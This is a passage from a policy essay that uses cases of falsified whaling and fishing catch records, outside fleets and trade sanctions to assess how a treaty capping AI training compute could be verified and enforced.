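Some of the secret records were also false. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell found in *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* that the *Dalniy Vostok*'s internal production report for 1967 left out 43 blue, 132 right and 124 gray whales that its scientists and inspectors had recorded. They used the scientists' and inspectors' figures, and estimated the sperm whale catch in years that had no true record. The total number of unreported whales could therefore be off by a few thousand, but its scale is not in serious doubt.

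The illegal catches became known 45 years after they began. In the two-fleet game above, even fleets certain to fish forever could sustain restraint only if they detected cheating within 13 seasons.

### Sperm whales of improbable length

The Soviet archives later helped expose false reports from Japan. Until 1972, whalers could not legally kill a sperm whale shorter than 11.6 meters. Few females grow that long, so crews that obeyed the rule would have had to let most of them go. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) compared the lengths that Japanese factory fleets reported in the North Pacific with those in the secret Soviet records. Ivashchenko and Clapham repeated the comparison for the Southern Hemisphere in *Stretching the truth* (2016).

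| Waters and years | Soviet females of at least 11.6 m | Japanese females reported as at least 11.6 m |
|---|---|---|
| North Pacific, 1968–69 | 824 of 12,578 (6.6%) | 1,525 of 1,568 (97.3%) |
| Southern Hemisphere, 1960–71 | 153 of 5,536 (2.8%) | 5,686 of 5,799 (98.1%) |
| Southern Hemisphere, from 1972 | 171 of 4,153 (4.1%) | 152 of 1,665 (9.1%) |

Neither better hunting grounds nor more careful selection explains the lengths that Japanese crews reported. In August 1969, two Japanese fleets in part of the eastern North Pacific reported that 454 of 461 females were of legal size. A Soviet fleet working the same region that month killed 250 females, of which only eight were long enough. Soviet crews also wanted the biggest whales, because their targets were in tonnes. Of the females Japanese crews caught in the Southern Hemisphere before 1972, 88.5% had reported lengths between 11.6 and 12.0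 meters, an implausibly narrow range for a wild population.

The sudden drop in 1972 is further evidence that the earlier lengths were false. Clapham and Ivashchenko attribute it to the new observers, but the Commission lowered the minimum length to 9.2 meters in the same year, so crews no longer had a reason to add length to a 10-meter whale. The figures can't show how much of the drop was due to the observers.

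If Japanese crews killed legal-sized females at the Soviet rate, about 7,100 of the 7,367 females they reported in the two earlier periods were under the legal length. Nobody knows whether the fleets also falsified the number of whales they killed, because no insider has produced the factory ships' true records. Insiders did reveal that Japan's coastal stations made false reports until at least 1987. The supervisor of an American observer program at those stations said the whalers misled his observers about where and when whales would arrive, and that the observers were lucky to see half the landings.

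In 1964 the Commission's scientists pointed out that far too many whales were at or just above the legal minimum size. In 1965 the Commission acknowledged "massive evidence" that whalers were breaking the rule on a large scale, but it took no action against any country.

### Too much tuna in the market

Southern bluefin tuna is a valuable fish, eaten mostly as sashimi in Japan. Australia, Japan and New Zealand began dividing a catch limit among themselves in 1985, and later set up the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT). The limit first became tight for Japan's longline fleet in 1989. *Considerations of the Implications of Large Unreported Catches of Southern Bluefin Tuna* (Polacheck and Davies, 2008) reports that concerns about unreported catches began soon afterwards.

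In December 1996 a surveillance flight found at least 50 longline vessels, 40 of them Japanese, in a prime fishing area that the Japanese government had closed. Japan tightened some of its rules, but the CCSBT did little to check catches independently. Its scientists could not agree how much unreported fish to allow for in their stock estimates. An analysis submitted in the late 1990s suggested that Japanese markets were selling more southern bluefin than the members' quotas allowed, but it was withdrawn over doubts about the data.

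The Australian fishing industry presented new evidence in 2005, and Australia and Japan agreed to an independent review. The reviewers compared the amount of southern bluefin tuna sold in Japan with Japan's reported catch plus its documented imports. Any excess had to come from catches or imports missing from those records. Fishers can falsify a logbook at sea, but they still need to sell the fish, and auction houses keep sales records for their own purposes.

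The calculation was difficult, though, because some tuna bypassed the auctions and went directly to supermarkets, while some went through two auctions and was counted twice. The markets also sold farmed fish from Australia and imports from Korea and Taiwan. The reviewers had to allow for all this, but outsiders could not check how they did it because the CCSBT kept their report confidential.

The best-known result is an overcatch of up to 178,000 tonnes over 20 years. World Fishing attributes this figure to Australia's fisheries minister, Eric Abetz, who was citing the review. That averages up to 8,900 tonnes a year. If Japanese boats caught all of it, Japan's annual catch would have been about two and a half times its quota of 6,065 tonnes. The head of Australia's fisheries authority had earlier accused Japanese fishers and foreign suppliers of catching up to three times the Japanese quota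 each year, according to *Japan allegedly stole huge amount of tuna* (2006). He valued the stolen fish at $2 billion, while Abetz said $6 billion to $8 billion. Both men represented Australia, which competes with Japan for the same fish.

The evidence for large unreported catches is strong, because the CCSBT itself concluded that they had gone on since at least the early 1990s. The amount is much less certain, and 178,000 is an upper figure. The review could not determine who caught the fish, according to the New Zealand government's *Southern Bluefin Tuna (STN)*. The CCSBT's scientists assumed that Japanese longliners took a significant proportion. Polacheck and Davies calculate that, if so, Japan's real catch was at least double what it reported.

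Japan rejected the review's findings but admitted some illegal fishing in 2005, which a Japanese official put at 1,500 tonnes. Australia's figures were also open to question. Its boats catch young tuna alive and fatten them in pens, so officials have to estimate what the fish weighed when caught. A separate review found that these estimates could be wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

In October 2006 the CCSBT cut Japan's quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for five years. Japan would give up 15,325 tonnes over that time, less than a tenth of the alleged overcatch. Even so, halving a quota is severe by the standards of fisheries bodies, and Japan agreed to it without admitting to the overcatch. The reported world catch fell to 11,540 tonnes in 2007, the lowest in more than 50 years, according to CCSBT's *Secretariat Review of Catches*.

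The scientists had relied largely on Japanese logbooks to estimate how many fish were left, and they could no longer trust the catches or catch rates recorded there. In 2006 they could not carry out a formal assessment, so they compared several possible histories of overfishing instead.

| Case | Cheating began | Others suspected it | Firm evidence emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | 1948 | Early 1950s | 1993 |
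| Japanese factory fleets, sperm whales | By 1960 | By 1964 | 2015–16 |
| Southern bluefin tuna | Early 1990s or before | Early 1990s | 2006 |

Most of the delay in exposing cheating came after people suspected it, because the other parties had no right to investigate or lacked evidence that the accused government would have to take seriously.

### Checks that do not rely on the suspect

The tags, the Soviet length records and the tuna auctions were useful because the suspected cheats did not control them. Researchers and regulators have since developed several checks of this kind.

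DNA tests can show which species a piece of whale meat came from, and often which individual whale. Researchers who bought meat in Japanese and South Korean shops have repeatedly found protected species. DNA can also be used to estimate the total number of whales sold. The more often different pieces match the same whale, the fewer whales the market probably contains. In a 2007 study of South Korean markets, Scott Baker and colleagues traced 289 pieces of minke whale to 205 animals and estimated that about 827 had been sold over five years. Official records for the same period listed 458 whales caught accidentally in nets.

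Japan and Norway keep DNA registers of the whales their crews kill legally, so a shop sample that matched nothing in the register would point to an illegal catch. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that both governments have refused to let outsiders monitor the registers. This makes the registers much less useful as evidence.

Trade documents track the fish from boat to buyer. Since 2010 the CCSBT has required a numbered tag and accompanying paperwork for each southern bluefin. An importer can refuse a fish without a tag. The system works best when most of the catch passes through a few markets, as with southern bluefin, and worst when people eat the fish locally.

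Many large vessels broadcast their position by radio to avoid collisions, and anyone can collect these signals, but a crew can switch the transmitter off and many countries don't require one. Radar satellites can detect a ship's metal hull at night and through cloud, whether or not the ship is transmitting. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared radar images from 2017 to 2021 with the public signals and found that between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking.

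Most of those vessels were not necessarily breaking any law, and some report their position privately to their own governments. Radar images can't show what a boat has caught. The study covered mainly coastal waters, so it would have done little to help find a whaling fleet in the Southern Ocean. But radar images do give inspectors a list of places to look within days or weeks, instead of decades.

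### Counting the chips

An AI treaty that relied on developers to report their own compute would have the same weakness as the whaling statistics. False reports could also distort the treaty's compute limit. If a developer trained a model with five times the compute it declared, its methods would look five times as efficient as they were. A technical body that believed the report might lower the limit for everyone to offset progress that had not happened.

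Several proposals from 2025 would combine independent checks so that a cheater would have to evade them all. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers: security features built into AI chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to the chips, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programs. If three checks each have a 50% chance of catching a violation and they fail independently, together they miss one violation in eight. The Soviet checks failed together because the inspectors and the people who compiled the catch reports answered to the same ministry.

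Chip accounting resembles the tuna review. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors can compare the number produced with the number governments declare. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses proposals for manufacturers and sellers to report every transfer of AI chips, and for an international registry that identifies each chip. Records of new chips could be quite reliable, but chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace because the starting count depends partly on what their owners declare.

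The count would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose the members own five million chips as powerful as an H100, and inspectors can account for 99.9% of them. The missing 5,000 chips, running at 40% of full speed, could reach the Scher draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations in about six days. A run thirty times that size, like the ten-thousand-chip example, would take them about six months. Ruling out a very large secret program therefore requires a much less accurate count than ruling out every forbidden run.

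### Inspecting the data centers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could also compare a building with its design plans to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, and ask equipment suppliers what they delivered and where.

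But knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is computing. A declared data center with 10,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 ceiling in under three days, so an inspector who visited every month would arrive too late. Inspectors need a continuous record of how the chips are used, but owners will want to keep their models and customers' data secret. Devices that measure the chips' power use or the traffic between them might provide such a record. Most of this equipment still has to be built or tested against a government determined to cheat. In the meantime, inspectors could ask for some chips to be switched off and sealed, which is easy to check but expensive for the owner.

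Scher and colleagues write that modern AI chips have security features that could support location and usage checks after a software update. They would use the results only to supplement other evidence. *International Agreements on AI Safety* cautions that hardware-based monitoring needs more feasibility research and might require governments to modify or retire chips already in use.

### Finding the undeclared ones

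Satellite images and electricity records are available now and work best for finding large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 14 megawatts (roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling), which takes a substantial grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment. Even the fastest frontier data center took about four months to build, so analysts might spot a very large one before its owner could start a forbidden training run, which is more warning than any fisheries check offers.

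A small site is much harder to find. About 320 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in 90 days while using around 450 kilowatts, not much more than a big supermarket uses. Electricity use alone also can't show whether a site is training a model, running one, or doing other industrial work.

Developers who wanted to cheat would probably spread their training across many sites, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Tracking each chip from factory to user could still expose a network of small clusters, and so could whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that checks focused on AI chips would fail if people could train powerful models on thousands of ordinary consumer devices.

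Scher and colleagues would have international inspectors interview staff mainly to spot-check what governments report. They expect whistleblowers to come forward, because states would probably sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. This is plausible for an American company, whose employees can talk to a journalist or regulator, but more doubtful for a secret state project. Soviet biologists were worried too, and some complained to the authorities, who stopped Mikhalev's pay for eight months. The outside world heard from them only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

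A treaty could make cheating easier to detect by offering whistleblowers money, legal protection and asylum abroad. Intelligence agencies could also look for secret chip purchases, though they might be reluctant to reveal how they found them. An accusation without evidence would leave the other parties in roughly the same position as Norway's whalers in 1960, with suspicions they couldn't prove.

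The table gives rough estimates of how quickly each check might reveal a violation. Nobody has tried any of them on an AI treaty.

| Check | Readiness | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras at declared sites | Ready, given access | Days for a removed chip; no direct evidence of its use |
| Sales records and a chip registry | Partly ready; older chips are a problem | Weeks to months |
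| Satellite images and power records | Ready for large sites | Possibly before the run starts; small sites may escape |
| Location and usage reports from chips | Needs research | Hours to days, if secure |
| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Needs research and testing | Hours to days, if secure |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Ready, given legal protection | Anywhere from days to decades |

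The checks that would detect cheating soonest need the most research. This matters because AI develops quickly. Amodei's proposed speed limit of 60 to 90 days would have little effect between countries if one took a year to learn that the other had ignored it. A fisheries body can review last season's catches and still have most of the stock to protect, but a yearly review of AI training could come after several more models had been trained.

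An early agreement could use the checks that already work if it set a coarser limit. Members could first ban new data centers above a certain size and count the chips in existing ones, rather than try to detect every training run above 10^24 operations. This limit would be less precise, but members could check it in the first year and add finer limits as the monitoring devices became reliable.

The choice of inspectors matters as much as the equipment. Soviet and Japanese whalers inspected each other when both had violations to hide and one was selling meat to the other. The United States and China would have stronger reasons to expose each other's violations, but also to exaggerate them or use inspections for spying. Including inspectors from countries without frontier AI companies on each team would reduce these risks.

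The treaty should also say what happens when evidence is suspicious but inconclusive. If a member's chip records are inconsistent, or a building draws far more power than its declared use explains, any other member should be able to demand an inspection within days without first proving a violation. The suspected country would then have to open the site or publicly explain why it refused.

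## States outside the agreement and late arrivals

A fleet whose government never signed a treaty can exceed the treaty's limits without objecting or falsifying a logbook. It also gains from the members' restraint. When members catch less, they leave more fish in the water, so outsiders need less time and fuel to find fish. Members also sell less, which tends to raise the price. If a cut by the members raises the price from $1,000 to $1,200 a tonne, an outsider landing 10,000 tonnes a year earns an extra $2 million a year, even before the stock grows.

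A shipowner in a member state can get the same advantage by changing the ship's registration, while the owner, crew and customers all stay where they are. Some countries, whose flags are known as flags of convenience, will register almost any vessel for a fee and take little interest in who owns it or what it does at sea.

### The *Sierra*

The most notorious whaler to work this way was the *Sierra*. According to the Earth Island Institute, an American campaign group, the Japanese company Taiyo went into pirate whaling in 1968 through a joint venture with Norwegian whaling interests. The partners fitted the *Sierra*, an old Dutch catcher boat, with a large freezer and a stern ramp so that one ship could kill whales, haul them aboard and store the meat. It flew the flags of the Bahamas, Somalia and Cyprus at different times. None of these three countries belonged to the Whaling Commission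 then, although Japan and Norway did.

In 1980 the general manager of the company that ran the whaling ship *Sierra* described its business to the British newspaper the Observer, in *Mystery of sunken whaler*. The *Sierra* had made 55 voyages in the Atlantic in seven years, and Japan was the market for her catch. By mid-1979 the company was expanding: it had added a second ship, had two more ready, and held an option to buy control of a whaling company in Madeira.

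Then Japan banned whale imports from countries outside the Commission, and a few weeks later the other members agreed to do the same. The manager said the company could no longer get a good price, so it stopped hunting and put its ships up for sale. Activists had rammed the *Sierra* that July, which may also have influenced the decision, and saboteurs sank the ship in Lisbon harbor in February 1980. Still, the company had defied the Commission for years and gave up within weeks of losing its main customer, which suggests that Japan could have stopped it much earlier.

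Traders got around bans of this kind by sending the meat through a member country. Taiwan was outside the Commission but South Korea was a member, so factories in Korea relabelled Taiwanese whale meat as Korean and shipped it to Japan. The importers included affiliates of Taiyo and Nippon Suisan, two of Japan's largest whaling companies, which said they had no way of knowing where the meat came from. But they had reason to suspect it wasn't Korean, because it came from Bryde's whales and Korea's quota for that species was only 19 whales. Three key crew members on one of the Taiwanese ships were Japanese and had worked for Nippon Suisan.

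### Newcomers to a recovered stock

Outsiders can also ask to join, which may hurt the members even more. Suppose ten states each catch 6,000 tonnes a year from a depleted stock. They halve their catches for five years, so each gives up 15,000 tonnes. The stock recovers and can then support a catch of 100,000 tonnes a year, or 10,000 for each state. The extra 4,000 tonnes a year makes up for each state's lost catch in less than four years.

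If five more states see the recovery and join, and everyone gets an equal share, each of the original ten gets 6,667 tonnes. That is only 667 more than before the cut, so each needs more than 22 years to recover what it gave up. If a state values next season's catch at 95% of this season's, as in the two-fleet game, the cut is no longer worth making, though it still would be with four newcomers. Fisheries economists call this the new-member problem. It can prevent a recovery from starting, because states that expect newcomers have less reason to cut their catches.

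Members of a regional fisheries management organization (RFMO) can't simply exclude newcomers. Under the 1995 UN Fish Stocks Agreement, states with a "real interest" in a fishery may join the RFMO that manages it. A state that has not accepted that agreement can also stay outside and fish anyway, so to get it to join, members have to offer it at least as much as it could earn alone. Some economists would make newcomers buy quota from existing members. That would compensate the states that waited, but a developing country may ask why it should pay Japan or Spain for fish that nobody owns.

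In the 1990s, Iceland bargained for a cod quota from outside the agreement between Norway and Russia. *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* (Calderwood and Ulmer, 2023) describes how changes in temperature and salinity brought cod into the "Loophole", a pocket of high seas between Norwegian and Russian waters. Icelandic boats followed the fish, and by 1994 the Loophole supplied about 7% of the Barents Sea cod catch. Norway and Russia barred the boats from their own waters, but the boats kept fishing in the Loophole. The three countries settled in 1999, after catches there had fallen steeply. With less to catch, Iceland had moved its demands closer to the quotas that Norway and Russia were offering.

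### The Donut Hole

In the Bering Sea, foreign fleets emptied a fishery before there was any agreement to join. By the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union controlled fishing within 200 nautical miles of their coasts, which covered most of the sea but left a patch of high seas in the middle called the Donut Hole. As the two countries pushed foreign trawlers out of their waters, their crews found a large stock of pollock, a relative of cod, in the Donut Hole.

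The figures below are in tonnes and come from a 2024 report by the Annual Conference of the Parties to the treaty that now covers the area. The last column shows catches around Bogoslof Island, in American waters, where scientists think an important part of the same stock spawns.

| Year | Donut Hole | Around Bogoslof Island |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 181,200 | none listed |
| 1985 | 363,400 | none listed |
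| 1986 | 1,039,800 | none listed |
| 1987 | 1,326,300 | 377,436 |
| 1988 | 1,395,900 | 87,813 |
| 1989 | 1,447,600 | 36,073 |
| 1990 | 917,400 | 151,672 |
| 1991 | 293,400 | 316,038 |
| 1992 | 10,000 | 241 |
| 1993 | 1,957 | 886 |

In 1989, the peak year, trawlers took more pollock from the Donut Hole than from the whole eastern Bering Sea. Three years later, the Donut Hole catch had fallen by more than 99%.

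American fisheries managers called for a moratorium in 1988, while catches were still rising. The fishing states were reluctant. Calderwood and Ulmer explain that the request looked self-serving because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had closed its own pollock fisheries. The objection seems to have had some merit, since the Bogoslof column shows that boats in American waters took about 970,000 tonnes from the spawning area in five years. The United States closed that fishery after 1991. In 1992, when hardly any fish were left, China, Japan, Poland, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to suspend fishing in the Donut Hole.

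They made the arrangement permanent in the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources* (1994), which avoids several weaknesses of the whaling convention:

- If the parties can't agree on a catch limit, a formula decides. Below 1.67 million tonnes of pollock in the wider basin, the limit is zero.
- When scientists can't measure the whole stock, they treat the American estimate for the Bogoslof area as 60% of it.
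- A government that wants to fish for research during a closure needs the other parties' approval.
- The parties must act to deter harmful fishing by outsiders, and each must try to stop its own ships from changing flag to escape the rules.
- New states can join only if every party agrees to invite them.

The formula also sets a condition for ending the closure, which the whaling moratorium never did. But the pollock have not come back. In 1998 the estimate was 720,000 tonnes, according to NOAA, the American ocean agency. The 2020 survey found about 345,000 tonnes near Bogoslof, which implies 575,000 in the basin (345,000 ÷ 0.6), or roughly a third of the level needed to reopen. The parties kept the 2024 limit at zero. The US Coast Guard knew of no fishing vessels entering the area, so the ban seems to be holding, although fleets would gain little by breaking it while there are so few fish.

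Japan still wants to reopen the fishery and points to signs of improvement since 2014. It complained when the United States suspended the Bogoslof survey for lack of money. The Americans replied that the stock was unlikely to change much within a few years. They may well be right, but the arrangement is awkward because the fishery can't reopen until a survey shows enough fish, and the United States, which pays for the survey, has a large pollock industry of its own. For 2026, American managers recommended a catch limit of 1.375 million tonnes in their part of the Bering Sea, according to the Alaska radio station KUCB (2025). That fishery relies mainly on a separate, larger stock, so better rules do not explain the whole difference between the two fisheries.

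### An Arctic agreement before the fleets

Two veterans of the Donut Hole talks, the American David Balton and the Russian Vyacheslav Zilanov, later helped bring about a treaty for the central Arctic Ocean, about 2.8 million square kilometers of high seas that ice used to cover all year. As the ice retreats, fish may move in and trawlers could follow.

Ten parties signed the agreement on fishing in the high seas of the central Arctic Ocean on 3 October 2018: Canada, China, Denmark (for Greenland and the Faroe Islands), the European Union, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Russia, South Korea and the United States. It entered into force on 25 June 2021. The parties promised to keep their ships from fishing there commercially until they know enough to manage a fishery, and to study the ecosystem together. The first term lasts 16 years, to June 2037. After that, the agreement renews for five years at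 a time unless a party formally objects.

Calderwood and Ulmer conclude that restrictions are much easier to impose before a fishery exists. No government had to scrap boats or face crews who had lost their jobs, and nobody could cite past catches to claim a larger share. The members also include the states with the main fleets that could reach the area, so the agreement began with few serious outsiders.

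The parties gave up little by agreeing to the Arctic fishing moratorium, but their reasons for agreeing differed. The United States showed some foresight. It closed its own Arctic waters to commercial fishing in 2009, with support from much of the Alaskan fishing industry, and so avoided the charge of hypocrisy that had hurt it in 1988. In 2012, two thousand scientists signed a letter calling for an agreement. Russia was slow to negotiate because its officials saw little at stake, doubting that a worthwhile fishery would ever develop. Its position changed when it saw that a moratorium could protect fish in its own waters. China, Japan and South Korea were only observers at the Arctic Council, the main forum for the region's governments, and the treaty offered them a chance to take part as full members.

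Governments gave up little by signing because the stakes were low. Even so, negotiations could not begin until a few governments cared about the future, and reaching agreement then took about ten years. The agreement has not yet been tested by a valuable fishery. If pollock or cod arrive in large numbers before 2037, any party that wants to fish them can block the next renewal.

Companies are already developing frontier AI, but negotiators could still copy the Arctic approach by limiting something no company does yet, such as training runs a hundred times larger than today's. Companies would give up little until they approached the limit. Because compute grows much faster than fish migrate, governments would have far less than ten years to reach agreement.

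### What outsiders could do under an AI cap

Under a cap on training compute, the simplest course for a state outside the agreement would be to obtain chips. A run of 10^24 operations, the main ceiling in the Scher draft, would take a single H100 about 700,000 hours at 40% of full speed and cost $1.4 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The ten-thousand-chip run would cost about $43 million. Almost any government could afford either, so members would have to control access to the chips, as the Scher draft proposes.

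The case of the *Sierra* suggests how companies might evade the treaty. A company in a member state could set up a subsidiary abroad, or rent chips in an outside country over the internet, which is much easier than disguising a ship. The treaty should therefore bind members' companies and investors wherever their computers are. Sellers in member states should also check who their customers are. A small trading firm that orders ten thousand AI chips deserves the same suspicion as a country with a quota of 19 whales that exports shiploads of meat.

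An outsider could also start from an openly released model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It would then skip pretraining and spend its compute on making the model more capable. Members can't recall copies already downloaded, but they can stop releasing better models. The best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best American ones. If China joined the agreement, the models available to outsiders would improve much more slowly than if it stayed out.

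A third method is distillation, in which developers send a stronger model a large number of questions, collect its answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. This can be much cheaper than working out how to build the same abilities from scratch. The questioning also looks a lot like ordinary use, particularly if the developers spread it over many accounts.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models. Distillation is common and is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much copying takes place.

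How long the leaders could safely pause depends partly on how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Distillation can bring a follower close to the model it copies but does much less to take it further. If Chinese companies progress mostly by copying, they might catch up with the paused leaders and then slow down, but if they progress mostly through their own research, they would probably overtake the leaders.

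### A seven-month budget

Finke assumes a seven-month American lead over China, based on a 2026 estimate. The figure is approximate, partly because companies have stronger, unreleased models. If it is right, and Chinese developers kept advancing at the Americans' present speed, they would catch up seven months after the American companies stopped.

Slowing down instead of stopping would not let the American companies delay their progress any longer. At half speed, they would keep their seven-month lead for 14 months, but by then they would have delayed their own progress by only seven. They could stop for a year without losing the lead only if their followers advanced at no more than 58% of the present American speed (7 ÷ 12), or for two years at no more than 29%. The extra year or two of study that Amodei wants would therefore outlast the lead unless something also slowed the followers.

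Chip controls and limits on distillation might do that for a while. So might China's signature, which would remove by far the most capable outsider. Finke assumes the NATO countries and China all sign, and expects them to press everyone else capable of frontier development to join. The remaining outsiders would start much further back. One that had to build its own gigawatt-scale data center would need about a year, based on the fastest construction plans Finke cites, though it could avoid that delay by renting. If an outsider gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members, Finke thinks the members might have legal grounds to leave even a treaty with no exit clause, because international law sometimes permits withdrawal after a fundamental change of circumstances.

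States that joined late would bring a version of the new-member problem. Unlike a fish stock, safety research can be used by a newcomer without leaving less for anyone else. But a country could spend a three-year pause building data centers for permitted uses, then join just before the members raised the cap. It could then start large training runs on nearly the same terms as companies that had given up three years of progress. Those companies would expect this and might refuse to pause. Members could reduce the problem by giving late arrivals a lower training limit for a few years. They would have to offer early membership on good terms to countries with little compute, or those countries could fairly complain that the rule existed to keep them behind.

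## Penalties and payments that secured compliance

Governments can penalize another government for ignoring a whaling or fishing limit by closing their waters, markets or ports to its fleets. They can also pay it to stop. The Whaling Commission and typical fisheries bodies cannot impose penalties themselves. A penalty deters if its size, multiplied by the chance that it will be imposed, is greater than the gain from ignoring the limit. Suppose a fleet earns an extra $10 million by overfishing and has a one-in-four chance of losing access to a foreign market. The threat works only if that access is worth more than $40 million to the fleet.

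### American fishing rights and Japanese whaling

The US Congress passed the Pelly Amendment in 1971, mainly to stop Danish boats from catching Atlantic salmon on the high seas. Denmark had lawfully objected to a ban on that fishery, so the treaty allowed the fishing that Congress wanted to stop. Under the amendment, the Secretary of Commerce can certify that a country's citizens are fishing in a way that weakens an international conservation program. The President may then ban imports of fish from that country, but does not have to.

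For several years, the threat of sanctions was enough. According to a 1986 Supreme Court opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the government certified countries five times for exceeding whaling quotas. The President never imposed sanctions, but each country promised to comply in future. Congress still thought the process too slow and lenient, so in 1979 it passed the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment, which covers only whaling and removes the President's choice over whether to impose sanctions. Once the Secretary certifies a country, the government must cut that country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half. If the certification still stands a year later, the country can get no new allocation (Sumi 1989, *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States*).

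Japan put its fishing in American waters at risk when it objected to the whaling moratorium. Miyaoka (2002), in *Counterproductive Pressure on Japan's Scientific Whaling*, values that catch at 130 billion yen a year, with 12,000 jobs, and Japan's whaling at 11 billion yen, with 1,300 jobs. Even if certification initially cut the fishing by only half, the expected loss exceeded the value of whaling once the chance of certification passed about 17% (11 ÷ 65). These figures are sales, not profits, so the calculation is rough, but the gap between the two industries is very wide.

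In a November 1984 deal, Japan agreed to end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to certify it for the whales it killed until then. Conservation groups had already sued to force a certification, and two American courts ruled for them. Japan announced that it would withdraw its objection but, according to *U.S. Sanctions Against Japan for Whaling* (2001), reserved "the right to withdraw the withdrawal" if the Supreme Court also ruled against the deal. The Supreme Court upheld the deal by five votes to four. If the conservation groups had won, Japan would have faced the penalty whether or not it promised to stop, so it would have had little reason to promise.

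The threat to cut Japan's fishing allocation then lost its force, for reasons largely unrelated to whaling. American law offered foreigners only the fish that American boats did not catch, and the American fleet was growing. Japan's allocation of Alaska pollock fell from about 942,000 tonnes in 1981 to 298,000 in 1986, according to the GAO, Congress's audit office. Miyaoka gives Japan's total allocation as 1,158,000 tons in 1984 and 104,000 in 1987. By then, the boats that depended entirely on American waters were earning 12.8 billion yen, about the same as whaling. Japan received no allocation for 1988.

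In February 1988 the United States certified Japan over its new research whaling and halved its fishing allocation. Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) called the cut "largely symbolic", because the allocation was already zero. Two months later President Reagan ordered his government to withhold all of Japan's fishing privileges, according to the Reagan Library (1988). After another certification in 2000, when Japan had already gone 12 years without a US fishing allocation, President Clinton refused to negotiate a new fishing agreement, according to his memorandum on The American Presidency Project.

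The United States could have kept its leverage only by continuing to let Japan catch fish that American crews wanted. Japan gave up commercial whaling and lost the fishing rights anyway, so its officials could reasonably conclude that giving in had gained them very little.

The United States could still have banned imports of Japanese fish, but no president did. Miyaoka explains that American fish exporters feared retaliation, because in 1988 they depended on the Japanese market more than Japanese exporters depended on the American one. In 1991 a trade panel also ruled against an American ban on Mexican tuna, which made such bans harder to defend.

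The United States halved the Soviet Union's fishing allocation in American waters in 1985, after Soviet whalers exceeded their share of the minke quota. Reagan decided that an import ban would not help change Soviet policy, according to the Reagan Library (1985). Soviet fleets hunted in the Antarctic for two more seasons before they stopped, so the cut lacked the quick effect that the threat had on Japan.

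Pressure can also make a government more stubborn. By the late 1980s, Japan's whaling industry employed fewer than a thousand people, and whale meat had become a minority taste. Miyaoka argues that Japanese officials held out because they considered the demands illegitimate, and that foreign pressure therefore kept the industry alive longer. The treaty allowed research whaling, and Sumi, a Japanese law professor, complained that the United States exempted its own Alaskan communities' hunt for bowheads, which were much more endangered than minkes. Nobody can show what Japan would have done without the pressure, but an industry this small had few other reasons to survive.

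### Markets and ports

Import bans can reach fleets outside a treaty, as happened when Japan stopped buying whale meat from the owners of the *Sierra*. In 1996 the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), an RFMO, told its members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, which offered flags of convenience. Panama joined two years later, and ICCAT then lifted its ban. Some owners moved their boats to other flags. ICCAT later banned imports from one of its own members, Equatorial Guinea, but it has never banned them from the European Union or Japan.

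A ban on one country's fish works only if customs officers can tell where a fish came from, so several RFMOs now require catch documents like those for southern bluefin. The Antarctic fisheries body introduced them in 2000 for Patagonian toothfish, a valuable species targeted by poachers. Its estimates of the illegal catch fell from more than 30,000 tonnes in 1996–97 to under 3,000 by the mid-2000s. The documents were only partly responsible, since much of the fall came before 2000 and naval patrols were also seizing poachers' ships.

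Governments can also detect illegal fishing at ports, because every boat has to land its fish somewhere. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, which took effect in 2016, they inspect foreign boats and refuse entry or services to those they suspect of illegal fishing. Boats can still evade these controls by using ports with lax inspections.

The European Union, one of the world's largest fish importers, has combined these tools since 2010. It accepts fish only with a certificate from the flag state. A government that controls its fleet badly gets a warning, called a yellow card, and if it doesn't improve, a red card, which bans its fish. Thailand got a yellow card in 2015. It passed a new fisheries law, put tracking devices on its larger boats and set up inspections in its ports, and the EU withdrew the card in 2019. Thai fishing companies have since lobbied to loosen the law. Sri Lanka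 tightened its controls within about 18 months of a red card. Cambodia, which sold the EU hardly any fish, was still under its ban ten years later. In the scheme's first decade, the EU never gave a card to China, which has the world's largest distant-water fleet.

The EU also used access to its market as leverage in a dispute over herring. In 2013 the Faroe Islands more than tripled their share of the Atlantic catch by setting themselves a quota of about 105,000 tonnes. The EU banned Faroese herring and mackerel from its market and closed its ports to the boats that caught them. A year later the Faroes accepted a herring limit of 40,000 tonnes and the EU lifted the ban. Between the ban and that agreement, the EU and Norway also rewarded the Faroes with a much larger share of the mackerel catch.

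Outsiders often can't tell whether governments punish the boats that break the rules. *Combatting IUU Fishing and Improving the Long-Term Conservation of Fish Stocks* (Wold, 2021) examined four regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs), including ICCAT. None published enough about compliance for anyone to check whether offenders received penalties large enough to deter them.

### Paying the seal hunters to stop

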